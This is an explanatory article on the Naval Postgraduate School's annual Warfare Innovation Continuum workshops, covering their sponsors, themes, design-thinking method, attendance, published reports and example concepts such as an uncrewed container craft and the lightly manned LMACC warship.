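# The Naval Postgraduate School's Warfare Innovation Continuum workshops and the concepts they produce

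## What the workshops are and how their themes are chosen

The Warfare Innovation Continuum workshops are four-day events that the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) holds each September in Monterey, California, to invent ways of using new technology in a future naval war. NPS is the US Navy's graduate university. Its students, mostly officers who have served several tours of duty, come from all the American services and from allied forces. At each workshop, they join small teams with early-career engineers from Navy laboratories, companies and universities. Every team gets the same question, called the design challenge, and the same fictional war, usually set one or two decades ahead. On the last morning, the teams present their best ideas to senior officers and sponsors. Many of the ideas involve uncrewed systems, which are vehicles with no one aboard, steered remotely or by software.

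Each workshop opens a Warfare Innovation Continuum (WIC), a programme of 12 to 18 months in which classes, wargames, theses and field experiments across the campus all take up one naval theme. NPS would do much of this work anyway. Lyla Englehorn, an NPS faculty member who has written up the workshops since at least 2012, explains in *Warfare Innovation Continuum (WIC) Workshop* (2021) that classes need projects and students need thesis topics, and that the continuum directs both toward a problem the fleet cares about. NPS names each continuum after the federal fiscal year, which begins in October, so the workshop of September 2024 opened the "2025 WIC". The years below are those in which the workshops took place.

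### The organisations behind the workshops

For most of the series' history the sponsor was the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER). Its founding charter is the Secretary of the Navy's *CRUSER Letter of Marque*, a memorandum of 1 February 2011. The memorandum authorised NPS to set up a consortium that would "shape generations of naval officers" through education, research, concept generation and experiments with maritime robots, and made the Office of Naval Research responsible for funding. The public launch followed on 31 March at a campus research fair called Robots in the Roses. The school's launch announcement, *CRUSER Brings Together Robotics and Unmanned Systems at NPS*, credits the charter to Robert Work, then Under Secretary of the Navy.

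CRUSER is a network with a research budget but no real laboratory of its own. It started with $200,000 in fiscal 2011 and $1.4 million the year after, and expected $5 million a year from 2014, according to Englehorn (2012), in *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)*. By September 2012 a little over 800 people from government, universities and industry had joined. The Naval Postgraduate School's *About the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* now puts the membership at 3,000. The consortium organises its work in two-year "innovation threads", in which a workshop produces ideas, researchers develop them and build prototypes, and a field trial tests the result. It wanted a concept workshop because the threads needed ideas to start from.

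The Naval Warfare Studies Institute (NWSI) came much later and has a wider remit. NPS commissioned it on 11 December 2020 and named it after Wayne P. Hughes Jr., a retired captain and NPS professor whose book *Fleet Tactics* is a standard text for naval officers. Its job is to give the Navy and Marine Corps a single point of contact when they want the school's help with any warfighting problem, robotic or not. In the school's *NPS Launches Naval Warfare Studies Institute to Expedite Fleet Warfighting Solutions*, Chuck Good, a deputy director of the institute at its launch, compared it to a concierge. The institute has since become the school's Office of Warfare Studies.

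### Origins, and a count that does not add up

The series goes back to February 2009, when NPS ran an innovation seminar to support Leveraging the Undersea Environment, a wargame sponsored by the Chief of Naval Operations (the Navy's most senior officer). Other sponsors then asked for their own workshops, on subjects that included undersea weapons, uncrewed systems, and self-propelled semi-submersibles, the low-riding craft that drug smugglers use. In September 2011, seven months after it was chartered, CRUSER co-sponsored a workshop with the Navy Warfare Development Command, which develops the Navy's concepts and doctrine. They co-sponsored another in September 2012, and a narrower event on undersea warfare followed in March 2013.

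According to Englehorn's 2021 report, the first workshop held as part of the continuum took place in September 2013 and was about spreading out air and surface forces. Watkins (2026), in *Longtime NPS Faculty Member Jeff Kline Retires Leaving Impactful Legacy on NPS*, writes that Kline, a retired Navy captain and NPS professor, "envisioned" the continuum in 2009. These dates can both be right if Kline had the idea four years before the school tied a workshop to a full year of coordinated classes and research. The 2013 date is harder to reconcile with the Naval Postgraduate School's August 2025 article *Staying a Step Ahead*, which describes the annual continuum as more than 15 years old. That age fits only if the earlier, free-standing workshops count as part of the continuum.

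The sources number the workshops inconsistently. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *Workshop Spurs Maritime Warfare Innovation* (2014), Kline called that September's workshop the fourth, which fits a series of September workshops starting in 2011. *NPS Annual Workshop Goes Mostly Virtual* (Lundquist, 2020) calls the 2020 workshop the 13th, but *NPS’ Warfare Innovation Continuum Drives Students’ Concept Generation* (Schehl, 2024) calls the 2023 workshop the "14th annual", only one higher three years later.

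The two figures probably reflect different ways of counting. Fourteen annual workshops by 2023 would put the first in 2010, close to the 2009 seminar. The higher count for 2020 may include events outside September, since the Naval Postgraduate School's *CRUSER Warfare Innovation Continuum (WIC) Workshop 2016* (2016) lists extra workshops in March 2013 and March 2015. If the count starts in September 2013, the 2023 workshop was only the 11th. It is therefore safer to identify a workshop by its year than by its number.

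### The themes

The Naval Postgraduate School's CRUSER web page *Warfare Innovation Curriculum Workshop (WIC)* lists workshop titles back to 2011. The school's *Warfare Innovation Workshops* covers the years since 2021, and its *Naval Forge 20XX* announces the 2026 event for 21 to 24 September. The table gives only the September workshops. "UxS" is Navy shorthand for uncrewed systems of every kind.

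| Year | Theme | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Revolutionary Concepts from Evolutionary UxS | New military uses for fast-changing uncrewed systems |
| 2012 | Advancing the Design of Undersea Warfare | Using American strength under water against an opponent who tries to keep US forces out of a region |
| 2013 | Distributing Naval Air and Surface Force Capabilities | Spreading ships and aircraft out instead of massing them |
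| 2014 | Warfighting in the Contested Littorals | Fighting in shallow coastal waters |
| 2015 | Creating Asymmetric Warfighting Advantages | Gaining an edge through the electromagnetic spectrum, with uncrewed systems working across sea, air and land |
| 2016 | Developing Autonomy to Strengthen Naval Power | What more autonomous machines would do to the design of a fleet |
| 2017 | Distributed Maritime Operations | Widely spread forces, allies among them, fighting as one |
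| 2018 | Cross-Domain Operations | Joining up forces in different domains, with robotics as the link |
| 2019 | Logistics in Contested Environments | Keeping forces supplied through a long war |
| 2020 | Resurrecting War Plan Blue | Whether the United States could mobilise for, and sustain, a long war against an equal |
| 2021 | Hybrid Force 2045 | A fleet that mixes crewed and autonomous vessels |
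| 2022 | Future Hybrid Force | New force designs from technologies that mature together |
| 2023 | Integrated Naval Campaigning | Linked operations by naval, joint and allied forces, from peacetime rivalry to war |
| 2024 | Non-Permissive Global Sea Control | Using the sea, or denying it to others, where an enemy can contest it |
| 2025 | The Future Fleet | What smaller, dispersed and partly uncrewed forces could add |
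| 2026 | Naval Forge 20XX | Building, maintaining and repairing the fleet with advanced manufacturing |

Lundquist describes War Plan Blue as a War Department study, made between the world wars, of whether the United States could support and sustain a major conflict. The 2020 workshop addressed the same question for 2035.

The workshops' themes have shifted, unevenly, from uncrewed technology to broader naval problems. In 2011 the organisers asked for revolutionary ideas from uncrewed systems, and the five areas that CRUSER selected afterwards ranged from countering drones to managing data. In 2012 the subject was undersea warfare, and teams were to explore what uncrewed systems could contribute to it. Autonomy was the main theme again in 2016, and the 2018 workshop was subtitled "the impact of Robotics and Autonomy on the future battlespace". Since 2019 most themes have been general naval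 concerns, such as supply, mobilisation and control of the sea. The exceptions are the 2021 and 2022 workshops on hybrid forces, but even there the teams had to consider the design of the whole force. The 2023 design challenge mentions only a "confluence of new technologies". In 2025 "future hybrid fleet" was one of thirteen topics that included sustainment, seabed warfare and the maritime industrial base. The 2026 challenge is about shipyards and repair and does not mention uncrewed vessels.

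This shift does not necessarily mean that CRUSER lost the argument. Ray Buettner, its director in 2014, wanted workshops to tackle an important naval problem with robotic thinking "integrated into it from the beginning", because he hoped this would change the Navy's culture. By that reasoning, a logistics workshop in which half the ideas happen to involve uncrewed systems would do more good than a workshop on robots. NWSI's broader remit does not fully explain the shift either, since logistics was the theme more than a year before NPS commissioned the institute.

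### Who sets the theme

In the early years, workshop themes came from the sponsors' own work. The 2011 workshop responded to a directive from the Secretary of the Navy for CRUSER to foster concepts for uncrewed systems in naval operations. Englehorn's 2012 report presents that year's workshop as direct support for the Navy Warfare Development Command's work on a Design for Undersea Warfare, which dated from July 2011.

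The 2016 theme came from published guidance. Admiral John Richardson, then Chief of Naval Operations, had issued *A Design for Maintaining Maritime Superiority* that January, and NPS built its workshop on autonomy around the document's first line of effort. Using public guidance lets the organisers show that their subject matters to the Navy's leadership without waiting for a request. But such guidance is broad, and no particular office has promised to read the workshop's results.

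OPNAV, the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations, requested the themes from 2023 through 2025. Its warfare development division, N72, asked for integrated naval campaigning in 2023 and sea control in 2024. Rear Admiral Anthony Carullo, who directed N72, made the 2024 request and then gave a keynote at the workshop. The 2025 theme came from N7, the staff's directorate for warfighting development. Kline told the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in 2025 that the continuum was getting "increasing attention" from OPNAV staff. NPS's event page for 2026 does not list who requested the theme, although Watkins writes that Navy leadership selects the topics.

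A request gives the teams an audience in the Pentagon with a reason to listen, which is the best argument for choosing themes this way. But if OPNAV asks for a subject, it was already interested in it, so the subject's later appearance in Navy plans is little evidence of what the workshop added. The school also has to wait for its customer to confirm the topic. In 2024, NPS opened registration while still awaiting confirmation of the overarching topic so that guests could meet their end-of-fiscal-year travel deadlines, according to the school's *Warfare Innovation Continuum Workshop*.

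The requested title leaves much of the theme undecided. Before the 2023 workshop, NPS used three summer courses, on campaign analysis, information warfare and networked uncrewed systems, to define the problem. It then divided the theme into eight lines of effort, including amphibious operations, contested logistics and advanced mining. Other offices can add requests at this level. N9I, the OPNAV directorate for warfare integration, tasked a student team with the mining line. For 2024, the organisers had identified ten possible lines by August and ran eight in September. The wording of the challenge also changed. Schehl wrote in a preview that the Navy was trying to "deter adversaries", while the school's account a year later used "deny", which is a rather different task and fits a workshop on control of the sea better.

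### From CRUSER to NWSI, and after Kline

CRUSER was still the sponsor in 2018, when selected concepts were to start its next innovation thread, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *WIC Workshop 2018*. By 2020 there were three sponsors. Englehorn (2020), in *Warfare Innovation Continuum (WIC) Workshop Resurrecting War Plan Blue*, lists NWSI first, then CRUSER, then a sister consortium for intelligent systems. That report is dated 9 November 2020, a month before the ceremony that formally created NWSI. In 2021 NWSI and CRUSER shared the sponsorship. NWSI's leaders chose which concepts to pursue, while CRUSER still paid for staff time to plan the workshop and write the report. By 2023 NWSI coordinated and supported the event, as Mena-Werth (2023) reports in *WIC Workshop Kicks Off NPS’ Annual Innovation Continuum*. CRUSER's web pages still describe it as a sponsor in partnership with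 NWSI.

The new institute nearly ended the arrangement. Englehorn's 2021 report forecast that Hybrid Force 2045 would "likely be the last workshop" to belong to a full continuum. Later workshops would each launch one of NWSI's research task forces, on subjects such as the Arctic or the maritime grey zone (hostile acts short of war), whenever Navy leaders set a new priority. NPS did hold a separate workshop in March 2022 on the balance of power in the western Pacific. But the September workshop returned that same year, along with a year of research and teaching, and has continued since. It is unclear why the plan changed. Growing interest from OPNAV is one possible explanation, though the recorded requests begin only with the 2023 theme.

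Jeff Kline also provided some continuity when the sponsor changed, since he was CRUSER's first director and was running NWSI when it opened. Kline is a former surface warfare officer who commanded the destroyer USS *Cushing* and then taught campaign analysis and naval tactics at NPS. He led the 2021 workshop and wrote its fictional war, and by 2024 he was director of the continuum. Englehorn called the whole programme Kline's "brainchild".

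Watkins reported Kline's retirement on 18 May 2026 and named no successor as director of the continuum. Kline had spent more than 47 years in naval service and teaching. The concepts branch of the Office of Warfare Studies runs the workshops, and Englehorn leads that branch, which makes her the most visible organiser still in place.

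## How a workshop is run, from recruiting teams to selecting concepts

The September 2021 workshop, Hybrid Force 2045, is a good example because Englehorn published its timetable and an account of the planning. Preparation took six months, the last three full-time. NPS holds the workshop in Thesis and Research Week, between the end of classes and graduation, so students from more than a dozen degree programmes could attend without missing lectures. However, students who are about to graduate leave before the year of follow-up work begins.

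### The method

The organisers call their method warfighter-centred design. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Design Thinking Community*, this is another name for design thinking, an approach to developing products that starts from the problems of the people who will use them. Englehorn traces it to Silicon Valley. The steps have changed less than the name, which was "user-centered" design in 2021, "human-centered" in 2022 and "warfighter-centered" from 2023.

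*NWSI Maritime Gray Zone Warfare Innovation Workshop* (Englehorn, 2021) describes the steps most clearly, using a smaller event that NPS ran two months after Hybrid Force 2045. A team begins with discovery, gathering facts from talks, readings and its own members. It then writes its own problem statement, a "How might we...?" question narrower than the general design challenge. Next the team diverges, putting every idea up on a board, and converges on one to develop. Finally it makes a prototype. The first prototype is often just a "flipchart pitch", in which the team explains its idea to other people, listens to their objections and revises it before pitching to a larger audience.

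The September 2021 design challenge was to work out how new technologies, operating concepts and fleet designs could make a naval force more effective. One team narrowed this to how to operate within reach of an enemy's missiles, and how to dismantle that threat so that existing ships could come closer. Most of the useful work probably happens when teams narrow the challenge in this way, since nobody can answer the original question in four days.

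The method suits software better than future warfare. Software designers can watch people use a product, but the organisers cannot watch anyone fight a war set in 2045. They therefore treat visiting experts, senior mentors and the team members themselves as the users. This is a sensible substitute when half the people in the room have served at sea, but a flipchart pitch can only show whether listeners find an idea persuasive.

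### The four days

On Monday, Kline presented the fictional war, Englehorn explained the method, and two panels of experts discussed world politics and the make-up of the fleet. The teams first met at half past two, for an hour and a half. On Tuesday, after a panel on emerging technology, they gathered information and began producing ideas. Wednesday opened with a panel on innovation in the armed forces, after which the teams chose the concepts they would develop and had the afternoon for a "final push". On Thursday, each team had 15 minutes to present its best work. Four teams presented in the morning, and the two that had worked on classified material presented in a closed session after lunch.

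The teams had 14 scheduled hours for generating concepts. Englehorn describes Tuesday as the day for producing options and Wednesday as the day for narrowing them, because "teams need to create choices before they are able to make choices". However, the organisers set aside most of Tuesday's late morning for gathering data and titled the afternoon session "Divergent to Convergent", so teams were meant to start narrowing their ideas within hours of starting to produce them.

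The panels took up much of each of the first three mornings. They gave some shared knowledge to engineers who had never served at sea and officers with no experience of ship design. They could also have steered everyone toward the same few technologies, and the organisers told teams they did not have to use anything the speakers presented.

### The scenario, the teams and the facilitators

Kline's scenario, Hybrid War 2045, used public sources to list the forces of each country involved, down to the number of Chilean missile boats. The organisers meant it to give teams a starting point without limiting them. Teams at the 2019 workshop did not have to address the whole war. Schehl quotes Englehorn as saying that the scenario shows students and researchers why their work matters, "whether it's viscous fluid in a robotics arm" or a new strategy for Southeast Asia.

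The drawback of describing an enemy in detail is that it encourages teams to tailor their answers to that enemy. NPS uses the same scenario throughout the following year, so a doubtful assumption in it can carry over into classes and wargames. The school has since involved more people in writing the scenarios. In 2025 it planned to choose three or four students as Ford Fellows, named after the film director John Ford, to learn storytelling from Hollywood professionals. The fellows now help produce the scenarios.

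Organisers deliberately put people from different backgrounds on each team. Englehorn told Weston (2022), in *NWSI’s Latest Warfare Innovation Continuum Workshop Examines the Future Hybrid Force*, that the aim is to see one problem "through the maximum number of lenses available". One 2021 team included engineers from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, two Raytheon employees, a Romanian naval officer and a member of Indonesia's defence university. With this mix, someone can usually spot an idea that will not work. Major Steven Anderson, a Marine who worked on amphibious operations in 2023, valued having people from industry say whether his team's ideas were "actually possible".

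But a mixed team has to spend some of its 14 hours explaining acronyms and getting acquainted. Company engineers may have a stake in what the Navy buys, and several of the mentors in 2021 also came from industry.

The organisers also prefer people early in their careers. In *Thinking Together, Winning Together*, an account of a related event for newly commissioned officers at the US Naval Academy, Maroon, Heimingway and colleagues explain that young officers have "no presuppositions as to why a particular solution will not work". That is a reason to expect more ideas from them, but choosing among ideas takes experience, and for that the workshop relies on mentors and senior reviewers. But in its notice for September 2026, the Naval Postgraduate School asked for "mid-career officers and enlisted personnel". The theme that year was building and repairing ships, and enlisted sailors do much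 of the Navy's hands-on maintenance, so the change may have had more to do with the subject than with the method.

Each team has facilitators who stay with it throughout. Englehorn thanks 14 facilitators for seven teams in the 2019 report and 11 for six teams in the 2021 report. Their job is to keep the team moving through the steps and, above all, to stop it from settling on its first idea. Steve Tomlinson, an Australian defence official who attended in 2022, found it "a real eye-opener" to watch people explore a problem in depth before jumping to a solution.

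A shortage of facilitators also limits the workshops. The Naval Postgraduate School says it needs a larger pool of them, and it ran its first facilitator training course in February 2023. It now also holds informal practice sessions and has facilitators rejoin teams as ordinary participants so that they can try out one another's workshop designs.

### Attending in person or online

The 2019 workshop took place on campus. The pandemic moved the 2020 workshop online, and in 2021 half the participants were in Monterey and half on Microsoft Teams, with a digital whiteboard for sharing ideas. Remote attendance saves travel and makes it easier for people abroad to take part. But it rules out classified work, so the two classified teams in 2021 met only in person.

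The 2021 event showed how easily a team split between Monterey and remote members can be disrupted. On Tuesday 21 September, the first full day of concept work, a regional internet outage divided one such team. The organisers moved its Monterey members to another team and rebuilt it with only remote members and facilitators. The first team lost half the people it had met the day before, and the second had to absorb newcomers just as it was starting to produce ideas. The rebuilt team still presented on Thursday, and the organisers selected several of its ideas.

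The 2022 and 2023 workshops also ran both on campus and online. By 2023 most people had returned to campus, where just over 80 of the 108 active participants worked, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *September 2023 WIC Workshop Quick Look Report* (2023). In 2024 one of the eight teams worked remotely. Grouping remote participants together avoids the weakness that the outage exposed, but it reduces the mixing that the organisers want.

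### Who takes part

| Year | People | Organisations | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 130 | 45 | 7 |
| 2020 | Over 150 | – | – |
| 2021 | 128 | 47 | 6 |
| 2022 | More than 138 | – | 7 |
| 2023 | 108 active, plus 73 observers | – | 8 |
| 2024 | 186 | 63 | 8 |
| 2025 | – | – | 8 or 10 |

The 2019 figures come from *Logistics in Contested Environments* (Englehorn, 2019), and the 2024 figures from *September 2024 Warfare Innovation Continuum Workshop Final Report* (Englehorn, 2024). For 2025, the Naval Postgraduate School's list of past workshops gives eight teams, while its page for the Office of Warfare Studies gives ten. Neither page gives an attendance figure, nor does the notice for 2026.

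These totals don't show how many people were generating ideas. The 2019 and 2021 figures include speakers, mentors and observers as well as team members. Weston reports more than 138 participants in 2022 but only 55 on the seven teams, or about eight to a team. The 2023 figure of 108 leaves out the 73 registered observers Mena-Werth reports. Including them brings the total to 181, close to the 186 in 2024. Attendance has grown since 2019, but much more slowly than the unadjusted totals suggest.

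The mix of participants has changed more than their number. NPS students made up about half the participants in 2019 and 2021, but by 2024 students and faculty together made up 26%. The number of NPS people fell from about 65 to about 48, while the number of outsiders roughly doubled. The amphibious team in 2023 had four students, two faculty members and eight guests.

This helps build contacts outside the school, but it is awkward for an event that the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) schedules around its students and values partly for what they learn. The organisers would evidently like more students to take part. When recruiting for 2023, NPS asked for at least five members per team, "especially NPS students!"

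### Selecting the concepts

The first selection takes place inside the teams, since each presents only a few of its ideas. After the final briefings, the organisers choose concepts of interest, the ones they want people at NPS to take further. In 2019 a CRUSER committee applied three tests:

- Is the concept feasible, both physically and financially?
- Is it unique?
- Is it testable?

By 2021 the institute's leaders had added another test, whether the concept solves a key problem or fills a key gap. This matters because an idea can be new, affordable and easy to test without being useful to the fleet. The reviewers also looked for ideas that matched the resources available for research, so they could reject a good concept if nobody at NPS had the money or expertise to pursue it. It is unclear how they weighed the tests against one another.

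In 2020 the teams presented nearly 30 concepts and the organisers selected nine, a little under a third. Kline has estimated that only about 10% of ideas are worth pursuing, but his estimate covers ideas in general, including the many that never reach a briefing. The 2020 rate covers only the concepts left after the teams had narrowed down their own ideas. If the teams had come up with about 90 ideas, three for each one they presented, the nine selected would be about 10% of the total, matching Kline's estimate. Selection is also a weaker verdict than "worth pursuing" might suggest, because it doesn't commit anyone to building anything.

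The selection rate varies a good deal from year to year. *WIC Workshop 2021* (Englehorn, 2021) reports that teams presented "over a dozen" concepts, of which the organisers selected ten. Six were for new work and four were to "enhance" work already under way. One of the four was a lightly crewed warship that an NPS research group had designed before the workshop and that a naval affairs website had covered in July 2020. Selecting such projects may be a good use of a workshop, but it is hard to reconcile with a test of uniqueness, and a selection rate that includes them overstates how many new ideas the four days produced. In 2019 the teams presented just over 20 concepts, but the organisers also drew on ideas that teams had submitted without developing, so a simple percentage for that year would mean little.

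### Do groups produce better ideas?

Psychologists have tested group brainstorming for decades, with poor results. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) found that groups talking together produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, whose ideas were then pooled. The main cause was that only one member of a group can speak at a time, so the others wait, and forget or drop what they were going to say. When the researchers made people in separate rooms take turns speaking, their output fell in much the same way.

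*Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) is closer to what the workshop does because it also examines how well groups choose among ideas. Some groups worked together from the start, while in others people worked alone before meeting. The groups whose members first worked alone produced more and better ideas, and were better at judging which of their ideas were good. Building on other people's ideas, which is standard brainstorming advice, did not help.

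Neither experiment closely resembles a four-day workshop. Both set short tasks that any participant could attempt alone, whereas a WIC team is supposed to combine knowledge that no single member has. A young engineer working alone might produce a long list of ideas that any ship's officer would reject at once. The workshop also has some features supported by the research, including advance reading for participants and, in 2019, individual workspaces in the team rooms. Still, the findings suggest a simple improvement, having everyone write down ideas alone before the group discussion starts. With eight teams working on one challenge, the organisers could test this by having four teams begin with silent writing and asking reviewers to score the results without knowing which teams had done so.

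The organisers would reply that ideas are only part of the purpose. Kline said in 2023 that "the real value is the connections made at the workshop between participants", and Randy Pugh, the institute's director, told Schehl that the participants would be the "ultimate product" even if no new capability or policy resulted. Englehorn stresses training. The Naval Postgraduate School reported in 2025 that she wants officers to learn the difference between complicated problems and complex ones, which keep changing as officers work on them, before they face complex problems in the fleet.

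If that is the goal, mixed teams make sense even if they produce somewhat fewer good ideas, since people who work alone in separate rooms make few contacts. But the falling share of NPS students then becomes a bigger concern. Kline has spoken of "at least 200 student officers" who came to think differently about the fleet. That figure must cover the whole year of classes and research, because the workshop that opened that year had only 181 people in total, including observers.

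The evidence for lasting contacts comes mostly from what participants told NPS staff during or soon after an event, when enthusiasm is highest. Georgianna Campbell, a Navy laboratory scientist who joined a team in 2019 and returned as a facilitator in 2021, gave a later account. She told Weston in 2022 that people from the 2019 workshop had directly affected her projects and brought her new ones.

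## What the published reports contain

A final report is mostly a write-up of the teams' closing presentations. In the 2021 report, Englehorn covers the design challenge, the selected concepts and the plans for the following year in 17 pages. The rest of the report consists of appendices, which contain a chapter on each team, biographies of the mentors, the full scenario and the timetable. Each team's chapter has a photograph, a roster with each member's speciality and employer, the team's problem statement, drawings, and a description of each concept. The chapters on the four teams whose work was unclassified also include the audience's questions and the answers.

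Each description summarises a 15-minute talk about two days' work, so few include costs or engineering calculations. The reports show who proposed each concept and which ones the organisers selected, but give no scores or reasons for the selection.

The results come out in two stages. Englehorn issued a few slides on the 2021 selections less than four weeks after the workshop, and the full report, about 75 pages long, followed on 10 December. The 2022 report was 158 pages, according to Englehorn, and the 2024 report was 192.

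### What the public cannot see

The Naval Postgraduate School's list of past workshops links to the reports for 2017 to 2020, but the school provides those for 2011 to 2016 only on request.

Some work is also missing from the published reports because it is classified, and the share of teams doing classified work has grown. One of seven teams worked on classified material in 2019, two of six in 2021 and three of eight in 2024. For the 2019 team, Englehorn lists the members and gives an address for requesting a classified annex. The 2021 report gives more detail, with a few pages of unclassified outline for each of the two classified teams. Still, at least two of that year's six new concepts of interest came from a classified team and are public only in outline.

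This probably skews the public reports toward speculative ideas, because an idea that depends on a missile's true range or a known gap in American defences has to be discussed in a classified setting. The public reports also leave out the work of the teams closest to current Navy problems.

### Supplying a war: the 2019 concepts

The 2019 organisers selected 13 concepts and sorted them into five types, with two concepts appearing under two headings:

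- **Communications and navigation:** for example, a swarm of high-altitude balloons that would relay messages and work out positions from the stars.
- **Organisation and policy:** a logistics command under a four-star admiral, an ordering system modelled on Amazon, a plan to rebuild the merchant fleet, and a cheap landing ship that companies could use in peacetime.
- **Ship-to-shore delivery:** mostly uncrewed craft that carry containers to a beach.
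- **Undersea infrastructure:** hidden stores of fuel and weapons on or near the seabed.
- **Concepts needing more development:** these included a scheme for stealing the enemy's fuel and treating it with additives.

The Autonomous Container Delivery Craft is typical of the delivery ideas. An ordinary container ship would stay out of danger and release a swarm of small craft, each built around a standard shipping container. They would travel half submerged, like the boats drug smugglers use, and change course on their own when they detected enemy radar. Near the beach, an inflatable float with wheels and a short-lived, powerful motor would push the container the last 20 or 30 yards. Losing a craft would cost little, though each could carry only a small load.

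The scenario directly shaped some of the other designs. One team counted 13 American submarines in the western Pacific with about 24 torpedoes each, or 312 in all. They faced 104 enemy vessels and nearly 2,400 Chinese-flagged merchant ships, many of which could carry military supplies. Even if every torpedo sank a ship, the submarines would run out. The team proposed ATLANTIS, a plan to hide torpedoes on the seabed years in advance and have uncrewed underwater vehicles reload the submarines, which would spare them a voyage of 2,000 nautical miles to Guam or Japan. The team conceded that nobody had developed a way to reload a submarine under water, and it had not worked out how to place the stores or restock them. The organisers selected ATLANTIS anyway, so they must have applied their feasibility test fairly loosely.

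Of the 2019 concepts, VADER most resembles something the Navy did later. American destroyers and cruisers fire many of their missiles from vertical launch cells, upright tubes set into the deck. Once the cells are empty, the ship normally returns to port, where a crane on the pier lowers in new missile canisters. Using a crane at sea is dangerous because the ship pitches and rolls beneath the load. The team proposed a frame that aircraft would deliver and sailors would assemble on deck. A hydraulic ram would stand each canister up over its cell and lock it in position, so that the canister moved with the ship.

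The Navy has since held trials of reloading at sea, but their resemblance to VADER does not show that VADER influenced them. The Navy already wanted the capability. A photo credit in Englehorn's report cites an August 2017 *Navy Times* article about plans to bring at-sea reloading back. VADER is also missing from the list of 13 selected concepts, so it did not go forward by the workshop's usual route. The idea could have reached the trials informally, since the team included an engineer from the Military Sealift Command, which operates the Navy's supply ships, but confirming this would take a trial document that cites the workshop or a team member who later worked on the trials.

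### What the organisers chose in 2021

| Concept | What it is | Status in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Enders GAM2E | Military planning redesigned for teams of people and AI | New |
| Kelp Road Initiative | Cables and equipment placed on the seabed before a war | New |
| JUJITSU "Belts" | Pods that wait on the seabed, then float up with relief equipment, electronic disruptors or explosives | New |
| Morpheus | Virtual training for people and AI systems | New |
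| RoAM Boat | A ship that makes and repairs parts for other vessels | New |
| Shallow Submarine | A small diesel submarine for coastal waters | New |
| LMACC | A small, heavily automated warship | Under way |
| Fast wing-in-ground-effect seaplane | An aircraft that skims just above the water | Under way |
| Carrier strike group resilience | Groups of small ships that take over patrols from carriers | Under way |
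| System-of-systems network | A network joining separate systems | Under way |

Half of these came from the two teams that the internet outage had reshuffled.

The audience's questions are often the most useful part of a chapter. The Kelp Road team planned to justify its seabed network by its humanitarian uses, such as restoring internet access after hurricanes. In a full-scale war, the same network would help knock out all digital equipment in an area and then reconnect only American and allied forces. Someone asked how the United States could legally justify leaving mine-like devices in international waters. The team answered that the system might deter a war altogether and that its materials should not harm the environment, neither of which is a legal argument. The plan also depended on allies allowing construction in their waters. The team wanted secrecy at the start but expected the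 network's military purpose to become known over the years it would take to build.

After the presentations, the organisers drew four lessons. Three were about equipment: the Navy should start building on the seabed now, use uncrewed vessels to repair and resupply the fleet, and put cheap, mostly uncrewed forces in front of its traditional ships. Kline told the team presenting the third idea that it resembled a two-part fleet NPS had already studied, though he thought the team had "put some real meat on it".

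The remaining lesson, which the organisers called human-in-the-loop machine learning, was about training software. In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples paired with answers. The organisers wanted officers to play through many tactical situations in wargames, with each decision serving as the answer to one situation. Kline singled this out as one of the most unusual ideas in the Enders team's presentation because the training data would come from people working through scenarios instead of from existing databases.

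Training a program on decisions recorded in wargames is attractive for naval warfare because there are few modern battles to learn from. But the officers' choices in a wargame are not always the ones that would have worked. The program would pick up the players' habits, along with any mistakes in the scenario about how an enemy behaves. The organisers would need a separate way to score the decisions, such as a simulation that estimated the result of each one.

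### The 2024 report and the latest workshops

Englehorn lists themes that recurred across the eight teams' concepts at the 2024 workshop on sea control. The teams favoured dispersed forces that could survive losses, backup systems, international cooperation and new technology used in unexpected ways. They also considered the physical environment, the difficulty of putting ideas into service, and whether people would trust new systems. Most of these themes would fit any workshop in the series. Dispersal and backup, for instance, were already central to the 2019 logistics concepts. The themes show which assumptions the participants shared, but they are too general for a planner to use in deciding what to buy or test.

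Less is public about the two most recent events. In the 2025 design challenge, published before the event, the Naval Postgraduate School asked how a future fleet could gain an advantage from swarms of uncrewed and minimally crewed systems, from separating capabilities from large ships, or from equipment that troops design and make in the field. The 2021 challenge had named no particular technology. If the 2025 teams recommended swarms, that would be weak evidence that they reached the idea independently, because the challenge had already suggested it. The 2026 notice, also written before the event, lists no concepts.

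### LMACC, a ship that was there before the workshop

The lightly manned autonomous combat capability (LMACC) is the easiest concept to trace over several years, and most of its history lies outside the workshops. Shelley Gallup, a research professor in NPS's information sciences department, originated the concept. Gallup and Trask (2019) studied it for N9, the OPNAV office for warfare systems, in *Analysis of a Lightly Manned Autonomous Combat Capability (LMAAC) Concept*, almost two years before the 2021 workshop. NPS's *LMACC Welcome* also calls the ship Sea Fighter, an older name that Kline coined with Wayne Hughes.

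Gallup was a mentor at the 2021 workshop. Ben DiDonato, who is responsible for the ship's weapons and most of its engineering, was on the team that presented it. The roster lists him in Gallup's department. A second team also built its plan around LMACC. The workshop therefore gave an existing project a new audience and a place in a larger plan.

The 2021 version was about 200 feet long, displaced 600 tons and could sail more than 7,500 nautical miles. It had a crew of 15, eight long-range anti-ship missiles and 36 smaller ones. Its place was in the middle of a force arranged in three layers:

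1. In front, small uncrewed vehicles would find targets.
2. Behind them, LMACCs and medium-sized uncrewed vessels would do most of the early fighting.
3. The carriers and destroyers would stay at the back until the forward layers had worn down the enemy's defences.

The seaplane and the Shallow Submarine would carry troops, fuel and small vehicles between the layers. To avoid giving itself away, LMACC would rely on cameras and a commercial navigation radar, which would help it blend in with civilian ships. Uncrewed vessels would spot the enemy for it, and its missiles would fly indirect routes to disguise their launch point.

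The team put missiles only on the crewed ship. An uncrewed vessel is easy to board, and the team expected Chinese forces to jam its communications while boarding, leaving its limited software to control its response. The law on what an uncrewed vessel may do in self-defence was also unclear, so if jamming prevented an operator from giving permission to fire, the software would have to decide without a settled rule.

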